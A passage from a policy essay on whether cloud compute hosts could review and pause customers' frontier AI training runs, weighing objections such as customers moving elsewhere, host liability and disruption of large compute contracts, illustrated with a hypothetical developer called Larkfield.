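Evaluators may soon work inside some developers anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company accepts embedded evaluators but thinks other steps to slow frontier development have to apply to the whole industry. If those evaluators could tell Amazon when a model crossed a threshold without adequate protection, Amazon would need to run few tests of its own.

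The objection doesn't apply to Larkfield, which had no framework before Microsoft asked for one. Even at a company with a thorough process, an outsider's view is useful when the decision is close, because the people who decide whether to continue also benefit if the model succeeds.

#### The customer can train somewhere else

A strict provider could lose customers to a lenient one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a customer refused by one provider can split its work among several others or move to another country. Heim and colleagues thought oversight through cloud companies would succeed only if many countries adopted it. *Near-Term Verification Methods* suggests a platform where providers share information. This would at least show when a customer refused by one provider went to another.

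In the short term, scarce chips make it hard for customers to leave their cloud hosts. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted to "difficulties with compute" in May 2026, after demand grew far faster than the company had planned. Anthropic now has several suppliers, but Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes between capacity under contract and capacity that has power and permits. Hosts are in a stronger position. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes SpaceX telling the American securities regulator that Anthropic's capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage.

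Larkfield would have 10²⁶ FLOP of training left on day 60. If it could find only 10,000 similar chips elsewhere, finishing the training would take about 300 days. But it could use the model's hacking skills straight away on far fewer chips, so securing the saved copies matters more than delaying the training.

If the largest developers moved their training to their own data centres, only a law or the developers' own commitments could cover it. Reviews by cloud hosts would still be useful for newer companies like Larkfield, which can't afford to build their own data centres and are less likely to have good safety processes.

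#### A host that reviews could be liable

A cloud provider that knows nothing about a customer's model can say it had no reason to act, but reviewing the model could expose it to lawsuits. The customer could sue over a mistaken pause in training, and victims of a later attack could argue that the provider missed or ignored the danger. A contract can limit the customer's claims, as AWS's public terms do for interrupted service, but it can't bind victims who never signed it. American courts sometimes hold companies responsible for doing voluntary safety checks carelessly.

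Legislators could reduce this risk. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbours", legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice. They want these drawn narrowly, so that someone remains liable when an audit goes wrong. A similar rule could protect a host that promptly acted on an evaluator's finding, but not one that ignored it. Until then, a host that used an evaluator could at least show that it had relied on qualified outsiders.

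A provider that doesn't know what its customers are training also runs some legal risk. Deliberate ignorance is no defence under export law, and a court might be unsympathetic to a provider that had chosen not to ask about the largest training run in its data centres.

#### Stopping a run would disrupt a very large contract

Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Neither company can give notice before January 2027 under one agreement or March 2027 under another. A host would probably lose revenue by cutting off a tenant, since Sean reports that Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft change only as those companies deliver capacity. Developers face financial pressure too. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's commitments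 could reduce its margins if demand slows, so it would resist any delay to a new model.

But a review would rarely require the host to end a contract or take back the chips. A pause would stop the training of one model, and the customer could use the cluster for other work. Larkfield could train smaller models or run the safety tests it had put off, and Microsoft would still collect its rent. Even if every chip stood idle for two weeks, the lost rent would be about 16% of the contract's total. Musk's condition, by contrast, would let SpaceX take back the computing power.

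A pause wouldn't breach a contract that allowed for one. Hosts would need to add a clause allowing one to existing agreements, and a customer could demand something in return, such as a lower price or a longer term. Companies do renegotiate contracts of this size. Anthropic and SpaceX signed and amended several agreements between May and October 2026, more than doubling the monthly payment and postponing the date from which either side could give notice.
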